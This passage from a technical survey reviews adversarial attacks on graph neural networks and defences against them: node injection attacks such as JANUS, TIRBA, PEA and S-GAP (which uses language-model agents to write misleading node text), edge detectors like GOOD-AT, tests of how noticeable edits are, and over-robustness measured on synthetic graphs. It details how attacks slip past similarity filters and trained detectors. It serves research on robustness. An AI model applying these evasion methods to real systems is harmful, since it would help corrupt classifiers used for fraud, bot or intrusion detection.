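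The main idea is to imitate each added edge with an injected node. If an edge attack links target $u$ to node $v$, the injection attack adds a new node $w$, links it to $u$ and $v$, and chooses the features of $w$ so that the effect on $u$ is the same. The attacker can then adjust these features to do more damage. However, the two budgets count different things, since one injected node with two edges counts the same as one added edge.

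Chen and colleagues show that the extra damage has a drawback: as a gradient attack on this kind of model optimises $w$, its features become less and less similar to the target's. They measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for feature vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

Suppose the target in the four-feature example has features (0.3, 0.4, −0.4, 0.1). Its similarity to the real node is 0.14, and its similarity to the optimised node is −0.46. A defence that deletes every edge with a similarity of zero or less removes the optimised node's edge but keeps the real node's, so the real node now does more harm, although it is the weaker neighbour when there is no defence.

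A second theorem makes this precise for injections that start as imitations of added edges, when the defence deletes edges between nodes less similar than any linked pair in the original graph. Such injections then do no more harm than the edge attacks they imitate. The theorem also assumes that a node's features reveal its class exactly, which is far from true of real papers or accounts. The argument suits homophilous graphs best, because if many genuine edges join dissimilar nodes, a threshold low enough to keep them will also let more injected edges through.

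### Making injected nodes resemble their neighbours

An attacker can respond by making similarity part of the objective. Chen and colleagues define the homophily of a node $u$ as the similarity between its features and a weighted sum of its neighbours' features:

$$h_u = \mathrm{sim}(r_u, x_u), \qquad r_u = \sum_{v}\frac{a_{uv}\,x_v}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}.$$

Here $r_u$ is the weighted sum, $x_v$ contains the features of node $v$, and $a_{uv}$ is 1 if a link joins $u$ and $v$ and 0 otherwise.

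The attack then maximises its usual loss plus $\lambda$ times the average $h_u$ of the injected nodes. A larger $\lambda$ makes the nodes less conspicuous but limits the damage they can do. Chen and colleagues use this penalty instead of a fixed rule because a rule that deleted offending edges could delete every injected edge.

In tests with 38 defence models on six benchmarks, they found that the constraint let injection attacks get past defences based on homophily and outperform earlier attacks. In *JANUS*, Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2025) later measured the constraint's effect on TDGIA. The table shows the share of targets that two defended models misclassified. GNNGuard gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes, and FLAG trains the model on altered features. The last column is for Zhang and colleagues' own attack.

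| Graph and defence | TDGIA | TDGIA with constraint | JANUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, GNNGuard | 45.8% | 49.6% | 60.4% |
| Citeseer, FLAG | 43.7% | 47.9% | 50.5% |
| OGB-Products, GNNGuard | 80.5% | 90.9% | 93.2% |
| OGB-Products, FLAG | 75.7% | 87.3% | 98.1% |

The constraint raised misclassification by about four percentage points on Citeseer and 10 to 12 on OGB-Products, here a product graph with about 10,500 nodes. Chen and colleagues had found that unconstrained injection did little or no damage against GNNGuard, but here TDGIA without the constraint still left 46% of targets misclassified on Citeseer and 81% on OGB-Products. Before any attack, an undefended GCN misclassified about 25% and 23%, respectively.

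The large number of injected nodes may explain part of this. Zhang and colleagues injected 1,000 nodes into Citeseer, which has 3,327, and 2,099 into OGB-Products. Few real attackers could add 20% to 30% more nodes unnoticed, even if each one looked normal.

*Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) argues that existing injection attacks are often less effective against undefended models because they are designed to get past particular defences. Its attack chooses edges based on the target's existing connections, then generates features similar to those of real nodes. It queries the model instead of using a surrogate.

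### JANUS: imitating the graph as a whole

Zhang and colleagues argue that homophily captures only one aspect of what makes a node look real. They also point out that many injected nodes, each plausible in its own surroundings, can add up to an unusual graph. Their attack therefore tries to imitate both individual nodes and the wider structure. It trains a generator by reinforcement learning:

1. The generator reads the target's neighbourhood and produces features for a new node.
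2. It chooses which node to link the new one to, favouring the target's existing neighbours because this creates triangles, which look natural.
3. It queries the model and receives a reward based on how much the target's classification loss rises, with a bonus for a wrong prediction.
4. A penalty discourages features that are far from those of well-connected real nodes near the target.
5. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell edited graphs from real ones, and the generator learns to fool it.

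The penalty in step 4 comes from optimal transport, which measures the cost of moving one distribution onto another. Here, one of the distributions is a single point, the new node's feature vector $x$. As Zhang and colleagues write the formula, the cheapest plan moves this point to the most similar real node in the sample, so the cost is

$$\min_j \|x - x_j\|_2^2.$$

In practice, they use a smoother approximation, which is easier to optimise.

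The next table shows the share of targets that a GCN misclassified when each attack could add one node with one edge. G²A2C is an older attack that also uses reinforcement learning.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | OGB-Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | 25.1% | 21.9% | 23.2% |
| TDGIA | 31.2% | 44.2% | 70.9% | 95.3% |
| G²A2C | 39.1% | 50.3% | 73.4% | 96.0% |
| JANUS | 60.7% | 66.9% | 89.5% | 98.6% |

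All three attacks did much more damage on PubMed and OGB-Products, where features are continuous, than on Cora and Citeseer, where they are discrete. This is consistent with injection being powerful because the attacker can choose features freely, though the graphs also differ in other ways.

Zhang and colleagues used an isolation forest, a general-purpose method for finding outliers, to test whether the injected nodes stood out. They measured its performance by AUC, where 1 means it ranks every injected node as more unusual than every real one and 0.5 is no better than chance. On OGB-Products, the AUC was 0.90 for TDGIA with the homophily constraint and 0.48 for JANUS. An isolation forest is not trained on labelled examples of the attack, so a detector trained on JANUS's nodes might do better.

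Zhang and colleagues conclude that stealth helps an attack. Without either form of imitation, their attack's success rate on Citeseer fell from 66.9% to 43.2%, even against an undefended GCN. But imitation is a constraint, and a constraint can only rule out options, so the best possible attack without it is at least as strong. Imitation more likely helps by guiding the search towards useful nodes among a vast number of possible feature combinations.

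### One node and one edge

*Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (Lan and Yuan, 2026) also uses reinforcement learning and guides the search more directly. Its attack, TIRBA, has access to the model's scores and targets the class with the second-highest score. It averages the features of accessible nodes assigned to that class and steers the new node's features towards this average. A penalty limits the total size of the features.

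TIRBA always links the new node to the target and chooses further edges only if the budget allows. With a budget of one edge, the attack therefore chooses only the new node's features. The table shows the share of targets misclassified in this setting, with a randomly generated node for comparison.

| Model | Cora, no attack | Cora, random node | Cora, TIRBA | PubMed, no attack | PubMed, random node | PubMed, TIRBA |
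|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 19.8% | 23.7% | 63.8% | 23.7% | 62.8% | 88.8% |
| SGC (GCN without the ReLU) | 21.5% | 26.1% | 69.1% | 22.9% | 63.6% | 81.2% |
| APPNP | 31.4% | 34.4% | 68.7% | 28.1% | 61.0% | 86.8% |
| GAT | 21.0% | 22.0% | 51.1% | 23.6% | 63.4% | 94.0% |

On PubMed, a random node causes most of the damage, so a successful attack there is weak evidence of the attack's quality. On Cora, random nodes have little effect, and nearly all the damage comes from the choice of features. APPNP was about as vulnerable as the GCN, although it had held up best when Nettack changed edges. Lan and Yuan did not test models with defences.

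Lan and Yuan's figures also show how much injection results can depend on the set-up. Their results for TDGIA against a GCN are within three percentage points of Zhang and colleagues' on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed. On Cora-ML, however, TDGIA left 25.8% of targets misclassified in Lan and Yuan's study and 68.7% in Zhang and colleagues'. The figures for G²A2C differ similarly, at 35.2% and 72.6%. This is probably because Zhang and colleagues allowed continuous feature values on Cora-ML, while Lan and Yuan limited the features' total size.

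### Empty nodes with fractional edges

The PEA attack in *PEANUT* injects nodes whose features are all zero. Their connections make them unusual, because each node can link to a large part of the graph at once through edges with fractional weights.

An empty node can still do harm because it relays features between the real nodes it is linked to. For a two-layer SGC with output $Z=S^2XW$, where $S$ is the normalised adjacency matrix, the outputs for the real nodes change by

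$$Z' - Z = S_v S_v^\top X W.$$

The matrix $S_v$ contains the weights of the new edges. PEA maximises this change within a budget on the sum of the squared weights. The best solution gives each real node an edge weight proportional to its entry in the dominant eigenvector of $HH^\top$, where $H=XW$. The attacker cannot see $H$, so PEA uses the model's outputs $Z$, which takes one query. It then sets negative weights to zero, since a simple check on the input would remove them anyway.

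The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy an SGC lost on Cora, starting from 86.9%.

| Injected nodes | TDGIA | PEA | Random edge weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 135 | 16.0 | 41.6 | 33.3 |
| 270 | 29.5 | 58.7 | 56.4 |

PEA was weaker than TDGIA with 27 nodes but much stronger with 135 or more. Random weights did almost as well as PEA, so most of the damage comes from allowing fractional edges, not from the eigenvector. Fractional edges have an advantage because the budget is measured in squared weights. One hundred edges with a weight of 0.1 use the same budget as one ordinary edge, but their weights add up to ten.

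The attack is even stronger if the attacker can edit the normalised matrix directly. On Cora, two injected nodes then lower the model's performance by 59 percentage points. *PEANUT* recommends filtering the input, and a system that accepts only zeros and ones would block fractional edges. But systems for tasks such as traffic forecasting may need weighted edges and so be unable to reject them.

### Neighbours made of text

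On many real graphs, a node's features come from a text, such as a paper's abstract or a product description. An attacker who optimises the feature values directly may produce features that no readable text would have. *S-GAP* avoids this by writing the text instead. It attacks LLaGA, RGLM and TEA-GLM, three models that combine graphs with a language model.

The attack uses several language-model agents. One plans a text that keeps part of the target's subject and introduces a conflicting one. Another writes the text and selects nodes to link, choosing among those whose texts are least similar to the target's. It scores each attempt by how far a surrogate GNN's confidence in its original prediction falls. A third agent uses the score to give feedback for the next attempt or to end the search.

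The attacker can either inject one node with up to two edges or revise the target's text and change up to two of its edges. The table shows success rates on Cora among targets that the model had classified correctly.

| Change | LLaGA | RGLM | TEA-GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inject a node | 6.0% | 3.2% | 7.1% |
| Change only the target's edges | 27.1% | 15.3% | 8.3% |
| Change only the target's text | 15.5% | 16.8% | 41.7% |
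| Change both | 45.0% | 49.2% | 50.7% |

Across four datasets, injection succeeded on 0.6% to 12.7% of targets, while changing the target's text and edges succeeded on 23% to 57%. Much of the second attack's success comes from the text rather than the graph's structure. On PubMed, changing only edges made TEA-GLM misclassify 0.7% of targets, compared with 39% for changing only the text.

Injection was much less successful here than against ordinary GNNs. With one node and one edge, JANUS made a GCN misclassify at least half of the Cora targets it had previously classified correctly, compared with 3% to 7% for *S-GAP*. But JANUS, unlike *S-GAP*, can query its victim and choose features without writing a text. *S-GAP* does not test an ordinary GNN, so it is unclear from its results whether the language models are more robust or the attacker is more restricted.

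*S-GAP*'s new edges look much more natural than those of other attacks. A language model compared the texts at both ends of links on Cora and rated 67% of the original links highly plausible, compared with 69% of those *S-GAP* injected and less than 5% of those from the other injection attacks it rated. When the researchers undid the least plausible edge changes, *S-GAP* kept at least 85% of its success rate.

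### Training a detector on attack edges

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, argue that a rule such as "delete edges between dissimilar nodes" captures only one way in which attack edges are unusual. An attacker who knows the rule can follow it. Their defence, GOOD-AT, instead learns the difference from examples:

1. Train a GCN on the clean graph and keep it fixed.
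2. Attack the graph with PGD several times, which gives a different random set of edges each time.
3. For each attacked graph, train a small neural network to tell the attack's edges from the original ones. It sees the features of the nodes at both ends and the GCN's representations of them.
4. Before classifying nodes in a new graph, delete every edge that at least one detector flags.

With 20 detectors, accuracy on Cora was 85.3% without an attack and 76.8% after PGD had changed 15% of the edges. With five detectors, it was 84.5% and 73.4%. Adding detectors did not lower accuracy on the clean graph, even though an edge is deleted if any one detector flags it, which could remove many genuine edges.

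Li and colleagues also tested GOOD-AT on attacks that Mujkanovic and colleagues had designed against other defences. They scored each model by how far its accuracy stayed above an MLP's over a range of attack budgets. On Cora, GOOD-AT scored between 0.54 and 0.58, where 0.61 would mean no loss of accuracy. The undefended GCN scored between 0.32 and 0.58. GOOD-AT also did better than other defences in an inductive test, where the detectors could not have memorised the test nodes' edges.

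*GPromptShield* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of detector, but adds a learned correction to the features of the nodes at both ends of a suspicious edge instead of deleting anything. The paper mainly concerns poisoning attacks on models that adapt a pretrained GNN to a new task.

### An attacker who stays close to normal

A detector trained on attack edges may still miss an attacker who avoids similar edges. Li and colleagues tested this with two versions of PGD that have full access to the detectors. One adds the detectors' output to the attack loss as a penalty. The other runs PGD as usual, but when it draws the final edges, it discards any that a detector would flag and draws again until it has used the budget. The table shows accuracy on Cora.

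| Model and attack | 3% of edges | 9% of edges | 15% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary PGD | 78.3% | 72.2% | 66.4% |
| GOOD-AT, ordinary PGD | 84.3% | 82.7% | 81.6% |
| GOOD-AT, PGD with penalty | 82.9% | 80.5% | 78.6% |
| GOOD-AT, PGD with redrawn edges | 82.6% | 79.4% | 76.5% |

Both versions did more damage to GOOD-AT than ordinary PGD, but much less than ordinary PGD did to the undefended GCN. Li and colleagues conjecture, without proving it, that attackers face a trade-off because edges further from the distribution of normal edges do more damage but are easier to detect.

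They also overstate the result when they describe edges that evade the detectors as ineffective even against a plain GCN. GOOD-AT is essentially a plain GCN when no detector flags the new edges, and its accuracy still fell from about 85% to 76.5%, nearly half the drop that unrestricted PGD caused. This fits the earlier poisoning experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which an attack with a penalty for changing homophily kept about two thirds of its effect.

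The size of the detectors' advantage is also uncertain. Li and colleagues report that GOOD-AT reaches 81.6% accuracy in this test under ordinary PGD at a 15% budget, but at most 76.8% in their test of different numbers of detectors. That gap is as large as the difference in accuracy between ordinary PGD and the version with redrawn edges.

The version with redrawn edges ignores the detectors during optimisation and is left with whichever edges they miss. An attack that excluded detectable edges from the start could probably do more damage, because it would search only among the others. EvA, the genetic search by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, could include the detectors in the model it attacks, since it needs no gradients.

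Li and colleagues also left out node injection and changes to features, and trained their detectors on edges between existing nodes. JANUS suggests that injected nodes can look ordinary and still do great damage, which would contradict the proposed trade-off, but the detector in that test had not been trained on injected nodes. A direct test would be to train detectors on JANUS's nodes and then let JANUS adapt to those detectors.

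## When does rewiring change the right answer instead of fooling the model?

Anyone can see that a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a few pixels change, but people can't check a rewired graph by looking at it. Suppose a paper has two citation links, both to papers on its own topic. An attacker whose budget is the paper's degree plus two, here four changes, can delete both links and add two to papers on another topic, leaving none of the original neighbours. If links are evidence of a paper's topic, the new links may justify a change in the model's prediction.

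Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, measured how often rewiring a node's neighbourhood changes the node's correct class. If this happens often, some attacks counted as successful have not fooled the model, and some models that look robust are keeping predictions that should have changed.

### Limits meant to keep changes unnoticeable

The simplest limit, a total budget for the whole graph, still lets an attacker rewire whole neighbourhoods. On Cora, a budget of 5% allows 263 edge changes, which is enough to replace all the neighbours of 65 papers if the attacker targets papers with two links.

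A budget per node prevents this concentration, but it keeps the right answer from changing only if it is small compared with the node's degree. Nettack's budget is the degree plus two, so the attacker can replace every neighbour of a node that has only one or two neighbours, and can give any node more new neighbours than it had originally. LR-BCD's limit of half the degree is much stricter.

Zügner and colleagues argued that a budget alone might not keep a graph looking realistic, so Nettack also tests whether the edited graph has a similar degree distribution. The test assumes that degrees follow a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. It estimates the exponent as

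$$\alpha_G \approx 1 + |\mathcal D_G|\left[\sum_{d_i\in\mathcal D_G}\log\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-\frac12}\right]^{-1},$$

where $\mathcal D_G$ is the list of all degrees in the graph $G$ that are at least $d_{\min}$. Nettack fits one power law to the original graph, one to the edited graph $\tilde G$ and one to both lists combined. It then compares how well they fit:

$$\Lambda = 2\,l(\mathcal D_G) + 2\,l(\mathcal D_{\tilde G}) - 2\,l(\mathcal D_G\cup\mathcal D_{\tilde G}).$$

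Here $l$ is the log-likelihood of a list of degrees under the power law fitted to it. $\Lambda$ is large if two separate power laws fit much better than a shared one. Nettack allows an edit only if $\Lambda < 0.004$.

An edited graph is mostly a copy of the original, so $\Lambda$ starts at zero and grows only as the edits shift the degrees. This makes the threshold of 0.004 less strict than it would be for two large graphs drawn independently from the same power law. For those, $\Lambda$ would exceed 0.004 in 95% of cases, whereas a conventional test would flag only 5%.

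Some edits do not shift them. Gosch and colleagues describe a swap that starts with one link between two papers on topic A and another between two papers on topic B. The attacker deletes both links and connects each A paper to a different B paper. Every paper keeps its degree, so $\Lambda$ is exactly zero, but two links within topics have been replaced by links between topics. Repeating the swap can turn a homophilous graph into a heterophilous one. If the swapped papers have matching degrees, the swap also preserves degree assortativity, the tendency of nodes to link to others of similar degree, which other researchers had proposed as a measure of noticeability.

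Attackers can also get around such tests without exact swaps. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, examined Nettack's test and three others, which compare degrees, clustering or the similarity of neighbours' features. They used PGD on Cora to generate four times as many attack edges as the budget allowed, then selected the edges that least affected each test. This lowered the tests' scores by 64% to 100% and weakened the attack's effect on accuracy by at most two percentage points. None of the tests found a statistically significant change until the attacker had altered more than 10% of the edges. Jo and colleagues used the conventional 5% significance level, so Nettack's test, with its lower threshold, would probably detect the changes sooner.

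Their alternative, HideNSeek, trains a model to tell a graph's edges from random unconnected pairs of nodes. Training ignores the least plausible edges because they may come from an attack. HideNSeek measures how well the model's scores separate attack edges from original ones. For a 10% PGD attack on Cora, the AUC was 0.87. Comparing the features of the two linked nodes gave 0.81, and models that used only degrees, only clustering or only each node's similarity to its neighbours gave at most 0.74. On the heterophilous graph Chameleon, however, degrees alone gave 0.94 and HideNSeek's model gave 0.88.

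Detecting edits more reliably does not show whether they changed a node's correct label. One inconspicuous link may be enough to change it for a node with a single neighbour, while many obviously fake links may leave it unchanged.

### A graph whose best classifier can be calculated

To measure changes in the right answer directly, Gosch and colleagues generated artificial graphs with a contextual stochastic block model (CSBM). The model creates each node in three steps:

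1. Choose one of two classes with equal probability.
2. Draw 21 features from a normal distribution centred on the average for that class. The two averages lie $K$ standard deviations apart.
3. Link the node to each existing node with probability $p=0.633\%$ if they share a class and $q=0.148\%$ if they do not.

Each graph has 1,000 nodes. On average, a node has 3.2 links within its class and 0.7 to other classes, about the same as in Cora. The researchers then added target nodes one at a time.

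The Bayes classifier uses these probabilities to pick the more likely class for a new node, given its features, its links and the other nodes' classes. No other classifier can be right more often on average. Gosch and colleagues treat the Bayes classifier's answer as the right one, both before and after an attack.

If the two classes are equally large, the logarithm of the odds in favour of class A is

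$$\text{feature term} + (n_A-n_B)\,\log\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)},$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ count the target's neighbours in each class. Each neighbour therefore multiplies the odds by about 4.3 in favour of its own class. Adding a neighbour from class B has exactly the same effect as deleting one from class A, unlike in a GNN that averages, where the addition does more.

If a target has three neighbours in class A and one in class B, and its features favour neither, the odds are about 18 to 1 for class A. Adding one B neighbour lowers them to 4.3 to 1, a second makes them even, and a third makes class B more likely. An attacker limited to half the target's degree could add only two. Even this strict limit doesn't guarantee that the right answer stays the same, because two would be enough to make class B more likely if the features slightly favoured it.

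The table shows how often the right answer changed when the attacker linked each target to nodes of the other class. The first two columns of percentages give the Bayes classifier's accuracy without an attack.

| $K$ | Accuracy from features alone | Accuracy with links | Right answer changed: one link added | Links added = degree | Links added = degree + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0% | 90.3% | 11.2% | 60.0% | 100% |
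| 1 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 55.4% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 4.4% | 39.6% | 80.5% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 21.9% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 3.2% | 9.1% |

The 99.4% figure follows almost directly from the arithmetic. Even if all of a node's original neighbours share its class, a budget of the node's degree plus two is enough to give it two more neighbours from the other class than from its own, which makes the odds 18 to 1 against the original class. At $K=1$, the features outweigh these odds for fewer than 1% of nodes. When the features are very informative, as at $K=5$, the same budget rarely changes the right answer.

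### Over-robustness

Let $f$ be the model under attack and $g$ the Bayes classifier, and suppose they agree on a node in the clean graph $G$. After an attack produces $\tilde G$, two kinds of error are possible:

| | Right answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | unchanged: $g(\tilde G)=g(G)$ | changed: $f(\tilde G)\neq g(G)$ |
| Over-robust example | changed: $g(\tilde G)\neq g(G)$ | unchanged: $f(\tilde G)=g(G)$ |

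In the example with four neighbours, an attack that flips the prediction with one added link has fooled the model. A model that still predicts A after five additions is over-robust, because B became the better answer after the third. Changing edges never fools an MLP, because it ignores them, but an MLP is often over-robust.

Gosch and colleagues measure over-robustness as a share of a model's apparent robustness. They count how many edge changes a prediction withstands, relative to the node's degree, and average this over the test nodes. They then repeat the count, stopping where the right answer changes. If the first average is 100% of a node's degree and the second is 70%, the model's over-robustness is 30%.

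The next table shows the results at $K=0.5$ with a budget equal to the target's degree. The weak attack links the target to nodes of the other class whose features are most like its own. This changes the right answer with as few edges as possible while making the change hard for a GNN to detect. Nettack and GR-BCD instead search for edges that fool a model.

| Model | Weak attack | Nettack | GR-BCD |
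|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 35.6% | 26.4% | not tested |
| GCN | 30.3% | 11.4% | 7.6% |
| GAT | 29.2% | 15.1% | 9.2% |
| APPNP | 30.1% | 10.1% | 13.1% |
| GCN with label propagation | 20.9% | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| APPNP with label propagation | 22.0% | 5.6% | 6.6% |

Under the weak attack, every GNN came close to the MLP, so around 30% of their apparent robustness was over-robustness. The share is much smaller under strong attacks because these usually flip the prediction before the right answer changes. Results from strong attacks with small budgets are still good evidence that GNNs can be fooled. Claims that a model withstands large budgets are more doubtful, since the model may be withstanding changes that should alter its prediction.

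When attacks are weak, counting cases where the right answer changed can also reverse a comparison between models. When Gosch and colleagues added random links between classes, label propagation, a method that classifies nodes from their neighbours' known labels, always looked least robust. Once they excluded cases where the right answer changed, it was the most robust method for $K\le0.5$. With strong attacks, the two ways of counting usually gave the same ranking.

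Gosch and colleagues ran Nettack with and without its degree test on a second type of artificial graph, whose degrees do follow a power law. The test made almost no difference to over-robustness.

### Using the known labels

A GNN normally uses labels in training but sees only features and edges when it classifies a node. It can therefore mistake a new neighbour from class B for one from class A if their features are similar. Label propagation uses the neighbour's known label instead. It repeatedly updates a matrix of class scores,

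$$F^{(t)} = \alpha\,D^{-\frac12}AD^{-\frac12}F^{(t-1)}+(1-\alpha)Y,$$

where $D$ contains the node degrees and $\alpha$, here a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the neighbours count. The matrix $Y$ contains the known labels and, in the combined method, the GNN's predictions for nodes without one.

In the synthetic tests, this reduced the GCN's over-robustness under the weak attack from 30.3% to 20.9% and raised its accuracy on clean graphs from 71.5% to 86.1%, much closer to the Bayes classifier's 90.3%. This also often made models harder to fool where the graph structure mattered. At $K=3$, where features are already informative, the GCN's accuracy fell slightly, from 94.0% to 93.2%.

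Gosch and colleagues also prove that accuracy and robustness need not conflict when classifying a newly added node, provided the model only has to keep its prediction while the right answer stays the same. A model that always gives the same answer as the Bayes classifier has the best possible accuracy and makes neither of the two errors. The theorem does not show that an ordinary GNN can represent such a classifier or that training will produce one.

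### An attack designed to keep the right answer

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AHSG*, tried to build an attack that fools a GNN without changing the right answer. They assume that a node's hidden representation has one part that determines its class and is shared by all nodes in that class, and another that varies from node to node. The attack works in three steps:

1. Train a surrogate GCN and record each node's representation after the first layer.
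2. Replace each representation with a weighted mixture of those from the same class, choosing weights that increase the model's loss while keeping the mixture close to the original.
3. Use PGD to find edge changes that make the GCN produce similar representations.

Mixing nodes from one class should preserve the shared part and change only the rest. Yuan and colleagues checked this on CSBM graphs with $K=0.5$. The last column of the table gives the proportion of nodes that the Bayes classifier labelled correctly both before and after the attack.

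| Attack | GCN accuracy | Bayes classifier still correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 92.4% |
| PGD | 60.7% | 83.2% |
| GraD | 59.3% | 78.3% |
| AHSG | 58.6% | 90.3% |

AHSG lowered the GCN's accuracy the most but changed the right answer for only about 2% of the nodes that the Bayes classifier had got right. PGD changed it for 10%, and GraD, another gradient-based attack, for 15%. Part of the drop in accuracy under PGD and GraD may therefore come from scoring the GCN against labels that were no longer the best answer.

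On Cora, AHSG lowered a GCN's accuracy to 64.6% by changing 10% of the edges, compared with 70.8% for PGD. Yuan and colleagues could not check whether the edge changes also changed the right answers on Cora, and their assumption about hidden representations may not hold for real papers.

### From synthetic graphs to real ones

Real graphs have no known Bayes classifier, and Jo and colleagues call extending the synthetic analysis to them "non-trivial". Gosch and colleagues looked for indirect signs. On Cora-ML, they linked papers to others from a single wrong class, starting with those whose features were most similar. Among papers that started with one link, the median paper kept its prediction after more than ten additions. This is compatible with the earlier finding that one well-chosen edge can flip most predictions on Cora, because a GCN's prediction can be very sensitive to one neighbour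 and barely change with ten others.

Label propagation made the GCN's predictions change sooner under rewiring and only slightly lowered its accuracy, from 87.1% to 86.7%. Gosch and colleagues take this as evidence of less over-robustness, but call the existence of over-robustness on real graphs a conjecture. The correct labels after rewiring are unknown, so an earlier change could also mean that the model had become easier to fool.

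The synthetic results should apply best to graphs where edges matter as much as they did in the experiments. In the earlier comparison on Pubmed, an MLP was about as accurate as most GNNs before the attack, which resembles the bottom rows of the synthetic table, where new links seldom change the right answer. On Cora, a model that didn't use edges was 24 percentage points less accurate than a GCN, so changes in the right answer are more plausible there. But those models learned from only lists of words and 140 labels, and someone who read the papers could probably identify most topics without any links.

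Some tasks avoid this problem because the right answer can be recalculated after every edit, whereas no comparable formula gives a node's topic or account type. *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses one such task, counting small patterns such as cycles of four nodes. One of its tests allows only edits that leave the count unchanged. A stricter test also requires the same patterns to remain, since an edit can destroy one pattern and create another without changing the count.

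Whether new links should change the answer also depends on where they came from. The Bayes classifier assumes that every link arose in the normal way, so it treats a forged link as real evidence. This can be appropriate for a hijacked social media account, because its new connections may show that its behaviour has changed, and a model that ignores them will miss the takeover. But a bot is still a bot after it befriends a hundred people, and in the intrusion experiments by Venturi and colleagues, a compromised machine remained compromised however many harmless connections the attacker added.

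## Do defences that filter or down-weight suspicious neighbours hold up?

Some defences try to limit the influence of forged links by deleting suspicious edges before the GNN runs or by giving them less weight. These methods seemed robust in early tests, where the attacker did not account for the defence. They lost much of that robustness when Mujkanovic and colleagues designed a separate attack for each of seven well-known defences.

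### Cleaning the graph

Jaccard-GCN, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares the features at the two ends of every edge. If $W_u$ is the set of words in paper $u$, the Jaccard similarity of two papers is

$$J_{uv} = \frac{|W_u\cap W_v|}{|W_u\cup W_v|}.$$

The defence deletes every edge between nodes whose similarity is at or below a threshold, then runs an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph. It works if attack edges join nodes with little in common, as edges from early attacks usually did.

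In this example, every node is a paper with ten words. The node from earlier has a score of +0.5 and two neighbours that score +1. An attacker can link it to paper P or paper Q, which both score −3.

| Neighbour | Score | Words shared with the target | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine neighbour A | +1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Genuine neighbour B | +1 | 3 | 0.18 |
| P | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | −3 | 2 | 0.11 |

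Without a defence, a link to either P or Q lowers the mean to −0.125 and flips the prediction. A filter with a threshold of 0.05 deletes the link to P but keeps the link to Q, so the attacker can still flip the prediction by choosing Q.

A threshold of 0.15 would catch Q as well, but the attacker could then look for a harmful paper that shares three words with the target. A threshold of 0.2 would delete genuine neighbour B and reduce the sum of the scores from 2.5 to 1.5. A new neighbour that got past the filter could then flip the prediction with a score of −2 instead of −3. The filter also cannot restore a genuine link that an attacker has deleted.

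SVD-GCN ignores the features and looks for unusual structure. It uses the singular value decomposition, which breaks the adjacency matrix into patterns of connection and gives each a size, its singular value. The defence keeps only the $r$ largest patterns:

$$A \approx U_r\Sigma_r V_r^\top.$$

Here $\Sigma_r$ contains the $r$ largest singular values, and $U_r$ and $V_r$ describe the corresponding patterns. The result is a low-rank approximation of the graph, with fractional weights between many pairs of nodes. SVD-GCN is based on the observation that Nettack's changes mostly affected patterns with smaller singular values, which the approximation discards.

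ProGNN learns a new adjacency matrix $S$ while it trains a GCN. Apart from the usual training loss, it minimises

$$\beta_1\|S-A\|_F^2+\frac{\beta_2}{2}\sum_{u,v}S_{uv}\left\|\frac{x_u}{\sqrt{d_u}}-\frac{x_v}{\sqrt{d_v}}\right\|^2+\beta_3\|S\|_*+\beta_4\|S\|_1.$$

The first term keeps $S$ close to the original graph, and the second discourages links between nodes with different features. The third is the sum of the singular values of $S$, which favours a low-rank graph, and the fourth favours a graph with few edges. ProGNN combines the ideas behind Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN. It relies on an attack making the graph less smooth and more complex.

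### Changing how a node uses its neighbours

GNNGuard also looks for dissimilar neighbours, but it repeats the comparison at every layer. Zhang and Zitnik (2020), who introduced it in *GNNGuard*, measure the cosine similarity $s_{uv}$ of the two nodes' current representations and set the neighbour's weight to

$$\alpha_{uv} = \frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_{w} s_{uw}}\cdot\frac{n_u}{n_u+1}.$$

The sum runs over the node's neighbours, and $n_u$ is the number of neighbours with non-zero similarity. The node's own representation has weight $1/(n_u+1)$. GNNGuard then removes edges that look forged and mixes each layer's weights with those of the previous layer so that the graph does not change abruptly.

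In the example, the cosine similarities are 0.4 and 0.3 for the genuine neighbours, 0 for P and 0.2 for Q. If the attacker links the target to Q, the formula reduces Q's weight from 0.25 to 0.17. The weighted mean is +0.21, so the prediction stays correct.

The code that Zhang and Zitnik released differs from this formula, and Mujkanovic and colleagues followed the code. The code removes edges with a similarity below 0.1, then applies an exponential function to the rescaled similarities, which makes the weights more equal. If we leave out the later steps of the calculation, Q's weight is now 0.23 and the mean is −0.03, so Q flips the prediction. This version of the defence relies mainly on removing edges below the cutoff.

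RGCN represents each node by a mean and a variance for every feature, instead of a single vector. In each layer, it multiplies each feature by $e^{-\gamma v}$, where $v$ is the feature's variance and $\gamma$ is a setting. With $\gamma=1$, a feature with a variance of 2 keeps 14% of its strength. This weighting helps if harmful messages have a high variance.

Soft-Median-GDC, the defence by Geisler and colleagues, replaces the average over neighbours with an approximate median. It first finds the median of each feature across the neighbourhood. It then gives each neighbour $v$ a weight proportional to

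$$A_{uv}\,e^{-c_v/\tau},$$

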